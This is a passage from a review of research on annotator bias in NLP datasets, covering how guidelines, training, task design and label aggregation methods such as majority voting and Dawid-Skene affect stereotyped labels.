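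The results do not show that factual questions reduce prejudice, or that they increase it. Whether language is obscene or a dog is large is partly a matter of opinion, so there is still room for annotators' assumptions. (Balagopalan and colleagues call their factual questions "descriptive", but they mean something different from Röttger and colleagues, who use the word for questions about personal views.)

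### Four guidelines and four groups of annotators

*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the choice of guideline affects disparity between groups of annotators. Argument mining is the task of finding claims and arguments in text. The researchers took 600 sentences from web documents, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage, and adapted guidelines from four earlier projects.

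The annotators were 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each annotator was randomly assigned one of four guidelines and labelled about ten sentences. Between 61 and 66 people from each group used each guideline. Every sentence received 16 labels, one from each group under each guideline.

The guidelines, from the least to the most demanding, gave these results:

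| Guideline | What annotators mark | Difference by politics | Difference by gender | Difference by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opinionated claims, whichever side they support | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| 2 | Claims that clearly support or contest something about the topic | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | Not significant |
| 3 | Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
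| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or contests something about the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

Under the last three guidelines, men marked more sentences as claims or arguments than women did, and conservatives marked more than liberals. Conservative men differed most from the other groups, even from conservative women.

The first guideline had the least disparity, but agreement under it was also low. This is possible because disparity measures only how often each group marks sentences. If liberals and conservatives each marked 60% of the sentences at random, their rates would not differ, but they would often mark different sentences and kappa would be around zero. The third guideline had the steadiest agreement between pairs of groups but the most significant political difference. Choosing a guideline for one measure would therefore not reliably improve the other.

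One sentence about the minimum wage tells readers to expect conservatives to "shout back that the idea is a job killer". Under the third guideline, the liberal woman and the liberal man both labelled it a supporting argument, the conservative woman labelled it no argument, and the conservative man labelled it an opposing argument. Under the more demanding fourth guideline, all four labelled it no argument, although that guideline increased disparity over the whole collection. With only one person from each group, the example cannot show how liberals or conservatives in general would label the sentence.

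The evidence that the first guideline reduces disparity is weaker than the table suggests. A non-significant difference under one guideline may not differ much from a significant one under another, and the researchers report no direct test of this. Their significance tests also treat the ten or so labels from each annotator as independent, which exaggerates the evidence for differences. The tests were not quite alike either, because under the second and third guidelines annotators had to say which side a sentence supported, so groups could differ in the side they chose as well as in how many sentences they marked.

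In an early pilot on another crowdsourcing platform, women marked far more sentences than men, the reverse of the main result. The pilot's groups were unbalanced, and one had only one member. The main study is much more reliable, but the reversal is a further reason for caution because it shows how easily a few individuals' habits can look like a gender difference.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that guideline complexity does not explain the disparities. In their results, however, the number of significant differences rises from none under the simplest guideline to two under the second and three under the others. They accept that complexity may explain how many sentences the groups marked, but not the patterns in agreement and model performance. Because the four guidelines differ in several ways at once, the experiment can't show which feature matters. The first guideline may leave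 less room for political views because annotators don't have to consider which side a sentence supports.

The researchers also trained a language model, BERT, on about 17,000 other sentences with their original labels, and compared its output with the new labels. Under every guideline, the model matched conservative men's labels worst or tied for worst, which may mean that few conservative men had worked on the original dataset. F1 differed by at most 0.04 between groups. The choice of guideline made a larger difference, about 0.1 within each group.

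### Why politics mattered in one experiment and not the other

Annotators' political views were associated with their labels under three of Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' guidelines. In contrast, Wessel and colleagues found that the effects of political views and attitudes to gender on ratings of media bias were both within 0.10 points, a range they had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

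The most likely explanation is that political differences cancelled out in the media study. Its articles came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. If conservatives saw more bias in left-leaning articles and liberals saw more in right-leaning ones, their average ratings could be the same. Wessel and colleagues recorded each outlet's leaning and each participant's politics, but they do not report how conservatives and liberals rated each type of outlet. In the argument study, conservatives marked more sentences overall, so the difference still appeared in the averages.

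The two teams also grouped people differently. Much of the disparity in argument labels came from conservative men, but Wessel and colleagues estimated the effects of politics and gender attitudes separately. Such an analysis would make a difference confined to one combination of politics and gender look smaller.

The limit of 0.10 points may also be less strict than it appears. Statistical models of this kind normally estimate the effect of one step on a scale, and the political scale ran from 0 to 7. If the limit applies to each step, very liberal and very conservative participants could still differ by up to 0.7 points, almost as much as the largest effect of the concept. A difference that large is unlikely, though, because Wessel and colleagues report that the definitions accounted for nearly all the variation their models could explain.

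Finally, the tasks may require different kinds of judgement. Deciding whether a sentence is a good reason to raise the minimum wage comes close to deciding whether one agrees with it. The media definitions directed participants to particular signs in the text, such as passive verbs or the choice of experts. This explanation fits the absence of political differences under the first argument guideline, but neither team tested it.

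### Features that affect labels

The best-supported way to change labels is to change what annotators look for. Wessel and colleagues did this by changing the concepts, and Balagopalan and colleagues by changing the questions. Researchers who want to know what a text establishes about someone's gender should ask annotators that question instead of asking them to identify "the nurse's gender". Detailed criteria can also make annotators more consistent when they start with different ideas, but further explanation of an unchanged concept has little effect. Annotators who write text themselves tend to copy the examples in the instructions, so the choice of examples matters too.

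When a rule contradicts annotators' intuition, researchers need to check whether annotators follow it. Äyräväinen and colleagues recommend pilot studies in which annotators explain their choices, which could reveal a shortcut that doesn't show up in agreement figures. Training annotators to use the guidelines may also help.

None of these six experiments counted labels that followed a stereotype without support in the text, so it remains largely unknown whether any of this reduces stereotyping. Sap and colleagues came closer to testing this with their instructions about African American English, which targeted a specific misunderstanding, but they had no independent standard to check the labels against.

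## Trials of training, reminders and task layout

A project can also keep its guidelines and try to change how annotators apply them, for example by training annotators, warning them about bias or changing how the task is laid out on screen. Researchers have mostly tested whether such measures make annotators agree more, and have rarely tested whether they make the labels less biased.

### Training and agreement

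Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement figures from 96 studies. Annotators in these studies chose which sense of a word a text uses, transcribed speech sounds (phonetic transcription), or marked features such as intonation (prosodic transcription). Bayerl and Paul counted training as intensive if it lasted at least two days or was described in the study as extensive, and as light if it lasted a day or less or was described as short.

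Only 100 of the figures came with enough information to judge how intensive the training was. The table gives average agreement, with the number of figures behind each average in brackets:

| | Intensive training | Light training | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 86% (28) | 75% (40) | 70% (32) |
| Prosodic transcription | 93% (11) | 83% (13) | 83% (10) |
| Phonetic transcription | 78% (16) | 67% (24) | 26% (3) |

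The first row doesn't isolate the effect of training, because it also compares different tasks. Word-sense tasks supply 19 of the 32 figures for untrained annotators but only one of the 28 for intensive training. The prosodic figures are a fairer comparison. They show 10 points more agreement with intensive training and no difference with light training. But the 28 figures for intensive training come from only five studies, and a project that provides days of training may also have better guidelines. None of the three tasks mainly involves judging people.

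Higher agreement after training may also mean that annotators have learned the trainer's assumption. Suppose annotators label sentences about nurses whose gender the text does not give. Before training, each independently writes "female" two-thirds of the time and "not stated" otherwise. Any two annotators agree on about 56% of the sentences (⅔² + ⅓²). A trainer who thinks the word "nurse" is enough evidence of gender corrects every "not stated" in the practice rounds, until annotators write "female" 95% of the time. Agreement rises to about 90% (0.95² + 0.05²). It would rise by the same amount if the trainer instead corrected every "female" until annotators wrote "not stated" 95% of the time.

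Some projects train annotators until agreement reaches a target, as Xue and colleagues did in practice rounds. Bayerl and Paul suspect that published agreement figures partly reflect such targets. They also warn against treating agreement as proof of correctness, since in their data experts agreed with each other as well as novices did, but mixed groups agreed less.

*Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) recommends training sessions, discussions to align annotators' interpretations, and regular feedback to reduce annotator bias, but does not test them. Trials of training that measure bias itself are rare. The closest are experiments with reminders and feedback during the task.

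### Opinions and warnings

To test whether a remedy reduces bias, researchers need a way to measure each annotator's bias. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018) proposed one for a task in which crowdworkers label statements as neutral or biased. They planned to use ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment. Each topic has a central claim, such as "Abortion should be legal", and four opinionated statements, two on each side. Workers receive guidelines with examples, label the statements, and only then rate how far they agree with each central claim. If opinions affect the labels, workers will call a statement neutral more often when they agree with it.

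This method separates bias from strictness because every worker labels statements on both sides. A worker with a firm view on all ten topics labels 20 statements that fit those views and 20 that don't. If the worker calls 12 of the first 20 neutral and 6 of the second 20, the gap is 30 percentage points. A lenient worker who calls 15 in each set neutral has no gap. The method also works when all the workers hold the same opinions, whereas a comparison between groups would miss their bias. Labels can still be wrong when the gap is zero. The statements come from collections of opinionated text, so the 30 that the lenient worker called neutral are probably mislabelled.

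*Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2019) reports the full trial. Workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if it matched their own opinion. The researchers compared three remedies: asking workers to predict other people's answers, reminding them about bias, and giving them personalised warnings. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) cites the trial as part of the evidence that changing the task can reduce some biases.

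These remedies may work less well for stereotypes than for political opinions. Most people know that others disagree with them about abortion, so predicting other people's answers may make them reconsider their own. But an annotator who pictures a nurse as a woman will probably expect everyone else to do the same. A general reminder has a similar weakness, since people can accept that bias is a problem without noticing their own. A personalised warning can be more specific, but the project first has to find out what each annotator believes. Any warning may also make workers overcorrect by labelling statements they agree with as biased to seem fair. Hube and colleagues' method could detect this, because the gap would become negative.

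### Race and predictions of reoffending

*The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022) tested a wider set of measures in two randomised experiments, with 949 and 910 crowdworkers in the United States. Workers read short profiles of real defendants, all Black or white, and estimated the risk that each would reoffend within two years. Each profile gave the defendant's race, gender, age, current charge, the severity of that charge and the number of earlier charges. Workers earned a bonus for accuracy.

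One group simply made an estimate for each defendant. The other six groups also did one of the following:

- They considered whether the opposite prediction might be right, and which details supported it.
- They estimated the risk for an imaginary defendant who was identical except for race.
- They spent at least 15 more seconds on the case.
- They saw what most earlier participants had predicted.
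- They saw the prediction of a statistical model, designed to wrongly predict reoffending equally often for Black and white defendants.
- They learned whether the defendant had in fact reoffended.

Workers in the first five of these groups could then revise their estimate. Those in the last group learned the outcome after their final estimate, so it could help them only with later cases.

The measures changed how often workers predicted reoffending overall. In the first experiment, workers who took more time or saw the model's predictions expected fewer defendants to reoffend than workers with the plain task. Those who saw earlier participants' predictions predicted reoffending more often than every group except the plain-task group. Duan and colleagues suggest that people moved towards the predictions they saw, since earlier participants had leaned towards predicting reoffending and the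 model had leaned the other way. No measure significantly improved accuracy.

The researchers measured fairness mainly as the share of Black defendants whom a worker expected to reoffend, minus the same share for white defendants. On ordinary profiles, no remedy had a significant effect. This is weak evidence against the remedies, because there was little bias to remove. In the first experiment, which used equal numbers of Black and white defendants with equal rates of reoffending, the gap in the plain task was only 1.3 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 6.5 points, among workers who also considered a defendant of the other race, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

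Telling workers the true outcome is the measure most like a practice round with feedback. It may have failed to help because workers can learn little from individual outcomes. A high-risk defendant may never reoffend, and each worker saw only 20 or 32 cases. Feedback on text labels could be more useful if a trainer explained why an answer was wrong.

Duan and colleagues also selected 17 profiles on which Black and white participants in an earlier study had strongly disagreed, each group being more lenient towards defendants of its own race. Each worker in the first experiment judged eight of these. The researchers divided workers by their scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people think past a quick first answer. The gaps between Black and white defendants, in percentage points, were:

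| Version of the task | Quick thinkers | Reflective thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain task | 5.0 | 24.6 |
| Consider the opposite prediction | 10.2 | 24.6 |
| Consider a defendant of the other race | 4.9 | 23.7 |
| Take more time | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| See earlier participants' predictions | 6.9 | 29.9 |
| See the model's predictions | −3.0 | 6.5 |
| Learn the true outcome | 2.0 | 19.2 |

The version of the task made a significant difference only for reflective workers. Among them, the gap between Black and white defendants was much smaller with the model's predictions, but considering a defendant of the other race hardly changed it. For all workers together, however, Duan and colleagues list significant differences only between the model's predictions and other measures, not between the predictions and the plain task. The Black and white defendants were also not matched on age, charge or record,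 so the gap may not be entirely due to race.

Surprisingly, reflective workers had the larger gap. Duan and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that the quick thinkers read less carefully. Their predictions were also less accurate, and a worker who barely looks at a profile can't treat defendants differently because of their race. A small gap between groups can therefore be a sign of careless work, and getting annotators to pay more attention could widen it.

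### Looking for evidence and recalling experience

Annotators can also prepare for a judgement by gathering information. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), raters judged possible misinformation either without research or in one of two versions of the task that included it. With research, raters agreed more with one another, across the political divide and with journalists:

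| | No research | First version with research | Second version with research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between one rater and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

These results are more informative than a rise in agreement alone, because the ratings also came closer to those of journalists, who serve as an outside standard. However, the correlation between liberals and conservatives doesn't detect a constant gap between them. It would still be perfect if one side rated every item a point higher than the other. Research also helps only when there is something to find, so it can't reveal the gender of a nurse in an invented sentence.

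In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked annotators to draw on their own lives. The 104 participants rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Before labelling, 60 of them read about a local dispute, such as a town hall meeting on housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their experiences. A language model turned each conversation into a short first-person account that the participant could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation.

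Participants who had reflected in this way gave higher harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029) and agreed less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 among them and 0.11 among the others. Both values are very low because the researchers had designed the posts to divide readers. Munir and colleagues count lower agreement as a success because they want what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation.

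Munir and colleagues also treat the drop in agreement as their main evidence that the conversation didn't simply push people towards the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This is not strong evidence, because pressure that only some people give in to would also spread the ratings out. The results also don't show whether the labels became less stereotyped. Personal experience can help a reader recognise a veiled insult, but it can also lead them to make an unfounded assumption about the post's author.

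### Labelling in pairs

People may judge more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. *PairWise* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to labelling political posts on social media. Two crowdworkers decide at the same time whether the same post is political, and both explain their answers in writing. Each can see the other's mouse movements, answers and political orientation. The researchers planned to compare the workers' labels with existing reference labels, and to vary whether partners knew each other's politics. The paper was published while this experiment was still under way, so it provides no evidence that the system reduces bias.

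PairWise lets workers see each other's answers, so they may copy them, and their agreement would then no longer measure reliability. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, workers who saw earlier participants' predictions seem to have moved towards them, and their judgements were no fairer. PairWise might work better because partners have to give reasons and can see who is watching. Even so, pairing people with different politics could expose a partisan reading of a post, but not a gender stereotype they share.

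Workers could avoid copying if they submitted their first answers before seeing each other's. The project's organisers could then measure agreement on independent labels, and see who changed an answer and in which direction.

### Screens and item order

The arrangement of the questions can change labels. In one study from the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), annotators labelled hate speech with the classification questions either on one screen or split across two. The labels differed significantly between the two layouts, and also between annotators with different first languages. In a second study, annotators became less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. The change was significant but small.

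Tiredness could explain the decline. Annotators may also get used to hostile language, or judge later statements against worse ones they have already seen. Neither study tested for stereotyping, and a difference between two layouts does not show which one produces better labels.

A small order effect can still create a false difference between groups. Suppose annotators label 30% of posts hateful in the first half of a task and 27% of equally hostile posts in the second half. If all the posts about women come first and all the posts about men last, women will appear to attract about 11% more hate speech (30 / 27). Showing each annotator the posts in a different random order prevents this, although annotators will still become more lenient as they go.

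Layout can also make one answer more work than another. In another of Beck's experiments, annotators who had to fill in the right value themselves were less likely to correct suggestions that they believed came from a model. A form that requires a written reason for "not stated" but not for "female" might similarly encourage annotators to guess.

### A checklist for task designers

With so many possible influences, a project needs some way to decide which ones to worry about. Draws and colleagues adapted a checklist for business decisions to crowdsourcing. It has 12 questions, each aimed at a different cognitive bias, or common tendency towards irrational judgement:

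| Bias | What the project should ask |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Could workers gain something by judging some items differently from others? |
| Affect | Could workers' liking for an item influence its label? |
| Groupthink | Can workers tell how other people judged the item? |
| Salience | Could some conspicuous piece of information sway them? |
| Confirmation | Could they rely too much on what they already believe about the item? |
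| Availability | Does the task involve people or concepts that tend to evoke stereotypes? |
| Anchoring | Could they judge items against one reference point, such as the first item? |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information influence them? |
| Sunk cost | Do they know from the start how long the task takes and what it requires? |
| Overconfidence | Could they overestimate their ability to do the task? |
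| Disaster neglect | Do they know the possible consequences of taking part? |
| Loss aversion | Do they have reason to fear that they won't be paid fairly? |

Draws and colleagues recommend going through the questions before collecting labels. Researchers who find a likely bias can measure it, change the task to reduce it, or report it as a limitation of the dataset. For example, to check whether workers favour products they like, researchers could ask them how much they like each product and compare the answers with the labels.

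The checklist's question about stereotypes (availability) is the most relevant here, but the answer would be yes for almost any project that labels texts about people. The checklist is more useful for flagging particular design choices. For example, its groupthink question applies to PairWise, where workers see each other's answers.

The researchers applied the checklist to a project that labelled the viewpoints of search results, and to crowdsourcing studies published at a conference between 2018 and 2020. They concluded that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority of those studies, whose authors had rarely considered them. This suggests that the checklist can identify risks that researchers overlook, but it doesn't show whether using the checklist makes labels less biased. To test that, several teams would have to design the same labelling task, with a randomly chosen half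 using the checklist. Annotators would then label the same texts under each design, including pairs that differ only in a cue such as gender.

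## Multiple annotators, voting and adjudication

Most projects collect labels from several people for each text and combine them, in the hope that the other annotators will outvote anyone who makes a mistake. Whether this removes a stereotype depends mainly on how many annotators share it.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five annotators label each sentence independently, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

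P(majority wrong) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three or exactly four of the five can be wrong. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Now suppose a stereotype makes each annotator wrong 60% of the time on certain sentences. With 0.6 in place of 0.2 and 0.4 in place of 0.8, the formula gives about 0.68, so voting makes these labels worse. Adding annotators strengthens both effects:

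| Each annotator's error rate | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

If one sentence in ten triggers the stereotype, voting among five annotators halves the overall error rate, from 24% to 12%. But the share of errors caused by the stereotype rises from 25% to 57%, so the remaining errors are more systematic and easier for a model to learn.

A tendency that annotators share can also survive voting when most of them are right. In enISEAR, the gap in emotion-labelling errors between men's and women's texts remained after voting.

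Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, studied gaps in how often different groups' items receive a label, such as when annotators mark comments about women as offensive more often than comments about men. They proved that as the number of annotators grows, the gap in the majority labels approaches the gap in the true labels, provided that enough annotators are reliable. In the worst case, where unreliable annotators are always wrong, reliable annotators who are right 75% of the time must make up more than two-thirds of the crowd.

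Majority voting among even a few annotators can amplify a bias they share. If each of five annotators marks 40% of the comments about men and 60% of those about women as offensive, a majority vote will mark 31.7% and 68.3%, widening the gap from 20 to 37 percentage points. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats the five labels as independent within each group of comments, whereas people tend to agree about a blatant insult.

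Singer and colleagues also report simulations in which voting widened the gap when there were fewer than 15 annotators. These simulations are weak evidence because half of the items were positive and the annotators erred equally often in both directions, so any gap should have come only from ties or chance.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which is still widely used, estimates how reliable each annotator is and what the true labels are at the same time. For a yes-or-no label, two numbers describe an annotator. Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" items that the annotator labels "yes", and specificity is the share of true "no" items that the annotator labels "no". The calculation has four steps:

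1. Take the share of "yes" votes on each item as a first estimate of the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Treat these estimates as the truth and calculate every annotator's sensitivity and specificity, along with the overall share of "yes" items.
3. Use those numbers to recalculate the probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

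P(yes, given the labels) = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the overall share of "yes" items, a is the probability of getting these labels if the true answer is "yes", and b is the same probability if it is "no". Suppose p is 0.5. One annotator, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, answers "yes", while two others, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, answer "no". Then a is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and b is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "yes" is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the more reliable annotator outweighs the other two.

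Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, meaning that one annotator's error on an item doesn't make another's more likely. A shared stereotype breaks this assumption because it leads annotators to make the same errors.

### How a shared stereotype becomes the truth

Five annotators decide whether each of 100 invented sentences refers to a woman. In 35 sentences, the text establishes that it does. Another 35 contain nothing that suggests a gender, and the remaining 30 mention a nurse without giving the nurse's gender, so the correct label for these 65 is "not stated". Four annotators label every nurse "female", and the fifth labels every nurse "not stated". All five label the other 70 sentences correctly.

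The model starts from the votes, which favour "female" by four to one for each nurse, and soon settles on "female" for all 30. The estimated error rates are then the reverse of the real ones:

| | Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| The fifth annotator | 100% | 100% | 54% | 100% |

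This result follows from the assumption that annotators make errors independently. If the four annotators had each wrongly labelled 30 of the 65 sentences independently, all four would have made the same mistake on only about three sentences (65 × (30/65)⁴). They agreed on 30, so under this assumption it is far more likely that one annotator often overlooks women.

The model can therefore do more damage than a vote. If only the fifth annotator and one of the others label a new sentence about a nurse, a vote is tied, but the model outputs "female". The method works much better when few annotators hold the stereotype. If one annotator writes "female" for every nurse and four don't, the model will correctly estimate that annotator's specificity as low and give little weight to those labels.

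A project can avoid the problem by estimating annotators' error rates from items with known answers, including some that invite the stereotype. Singer and colleagues tested a version that calculates these rates separately for each group the items describe. It gave the most accurate labels on simulated data and on predictions of reoffending, but a simple majority vote did better on toxic comments.

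### Adding the annotators' groups

An annotator's error rates are hard to estimate when they have labelled only a few items. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding demographic groups to a model of annotator error. Its method, GroupAnno, calculates each annotator's expected sensitivity and specificity from a general average, an adjustment for each group the annotator belongs to, and a personal adjustment. It trains a text classifier while estimating the true labels.

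Liu and colleagues first checked that groups of annotators label differently, using Wikipedia comments with about ten annotators each. Native English speakers labelled 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. The figures were 16.4% for women and 12.1% for men. They then compared individual annotators' sensitivity and specificity for personal attacks, aggression and toxicity. Age had a significant effect on all six measures, language on five, gender on four and education on none. But they treated the majority vote as the correct label, so a group that casts more of the votes will tend to look more accurate.

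They compared GroupAnno with majority voting and with a similar model that estimates only individual error rates:

| Share correct | Majority vote | Individual error rates | GroupAnno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, first simulated dataset | 71.6% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Labels, second simulated dataset | 75.1% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Labels, meeting transcripts | 78.6% | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| Classifier's predictions, toxic comments | 79.1% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

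Most of the improvement over voting comes from modelling individuals, and modelling groups adds 0.4 to 1.4 points. On the simulated data, GroupAnno estimated the group error rates to within 0.06, but the researchers had generated those data with the kind of group bias the model assumes.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the labels became less stereotyped. GroupAnno also could not represent the nurse example well, because in the model each annotator's error rates are the same for every text, whatever its topic.

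### Correcting for habits and for unequal rates

Other methods adjust the result without estimating who is right. *Debiased Label Aggregation for Subjective Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Wallace, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives an annotator's answer more weight the less often that annotator uses it. If an annotator answers "female" for 70% of items and "not stated" for the other 30%, each "female" vote counts 0.3 and each "not stated" vote counts 0.7. With five such annotators, two votes for "not stated" (1.4) beat three for "female" (0.9).

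Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, this method can overturn a habit that all the annotators share, whether or not the habit is justified. If 70% of the texts really are about women, it will replace correct labels. Wallace and colleagues tested the method on students' judgements of whether sketches were inspiring, not on text. A model trained on the reweighted labels scored about 20 points higher on F1 than one trained on majority labels. The test had no independent standard for which sketches were inspiring, so the higher score may only mean that the new labels were easier to predict.

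Singer and colleagues' remedy, FairCrowd, sets a different threshold for each group that the items describe, so that both groups receive a label at nearly the same rate. Applied to majority votes on whether 1,000 defendants would reoffend, it closed most of the gap between Black and other defendants without noticeably lowering F1. But equal rates are a questionable aim if the true rates differ, and they don't guarantee correct labels. Annotators could mark 30% of comments about each group as offensive and still pick the wrong comments.

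### Whose views majority labels represent

On subjective tasks, a majority vote also discards legitimate views. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels on the same items. For disgust in Reddit comments, 27 of 82 annotators had a Cohen's kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority. Each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, so these figures understate how far some annotators were from the rest.

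The sentiment data also included demographic information. Average kappa with the majority label was:

| Annotators | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| White | 0.42 |
| Black | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.42 |
| Conservative | 0.40 |
| Liberal | 0.38 |

Only the difference between White and Black annotators was statistically significant (p = 0.03). That difference was small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). A randomly chosen White annotator would be closer to the majority than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The significance is also doubtful, because the reported test implies about 2,390 observations, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators, so the test may have counted some people more than once.

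*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, claims that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Prabhakaran and colleagues' results give this only limited support, because men and women did not differ significantly in their agreement with the majority.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels, with demographic information where this is safe. Other researchers could then choose how to combine the labels, or look for groups that the majority often outvotes. However, disagreeing with the majority is not evidence that an annotator is right, because someone who clicked at random would have a low kappa, as would the fifth annotator in the nurse example.

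### Predicting each annotator separately

If a dataset includes each annotator's labels, a model can learn from all of them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with the Gab posts that 18 research assistants had labelled for hate speech. Their best design, a multi-task model, processes the text in shared layers, then predicts each annotator's label separately. It takes a majority vote of the 18 predictions to produce a single label.

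The researchers compared this with a standard model trained on majority labels, and scored both on how well they predicted the majority label:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task model | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The multi-task model was better overall and took only about 9% longer to train. It flagged fewer harmless posts but missed more hateful ones. The two models gave different labels to 1,945 posts. In 58% of these, the standard model had wrongly flagged a post that most annotators considered harmless, often one that contained a slur or the name of a social group. One example was "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" In another 22%, the multi-task model had missed a post that most annotators considered hateful. All the annotators had labelled "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" as hate, but only 44% of the multi-task model's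 outputs for it were "hate".

The multi-task model beat the standard one on only two of six emotions in Reddit comments, joy and sadness. Many of the 82 annotators had labelled too few examples of an emotion for the model to learn their habits. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four of the six, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree, which could help when each annotator supplies few labels.

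The separate predictions are most useful for flagging uncertain cases. In the hate speech data and for nearly every emotion, their spread matched disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. In the hate speech data, the spread, which can range from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could therefore send posts with a wide spread to human moderators. But if all the annotators share a stereotype, the predictions will all reflect it and agree, so posts it affects will look easy to classify.

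### When soft labels help

Whether soft labels weaken or preserve a stereotype depends on how common it is. The table assumes five randomly chosen annotators per sentence:

| Annotators who apply the stereotype | Average weight of the stereotype in soft labels | Majority labels that follow the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |

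Soft labels keep minority answers, which a majority vote usually discards. These are the dissenting answers when most annotators apply the stereotype, and the prejudiced ones when few do. If every annotator applies it, the two methods give the same result.

Soft labels are best suited to questions on which people can legitimately disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study in which a model that also learned to predict soft labels performed better, even at identifying parts of speech. This is evidence that soft labels can make predictions more accurate, but it doesn't show that they reduce bias.

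Suppose a sentence doesn't give a nurse's gender, and its label is 60% "female" and 40% "not stated". A model trained on this label may learn that the nurse is probably a woman, when the 60% only shows how many annotators assumed so. Projects should remove errors of this kind before treating the remaining disagreement as information. The split is also imprecise when there are few annotators. If 60% of all possible annotators would write "female", a random sample of five will contain exactly three who do only about a third of the time.

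### Adjudication by experts

Instead of counting votes, a project can let someone with more knowledge decide. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared feminist and anti-racism activists, treated as experts, with crowdworkers who labelled the same 6,909 tweets:

| | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 5.8% | 19.0% | 1.5% | 71.9% |
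| Crowdworkers, unanimous labels only | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 85.2% |

By majority vote, the crowdworkers labelled far more tweets as hate speech than the activists did, and agreement between the two groups was poor (kappa 0.34). On tweets where the crowdworkers were unanimous, their agreement with the activists rose to 0.70. Waseem concludes that unanimous crowd labels can be fairly good and suggests that experts concentrate on the disputed tweets.

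The comparison favours unanimous labels, because excluding disputed tweets removes most of the difficult ones. The activists could also skip tweets they were unsure about, while the crowdworkers had to label every tweet they saw.

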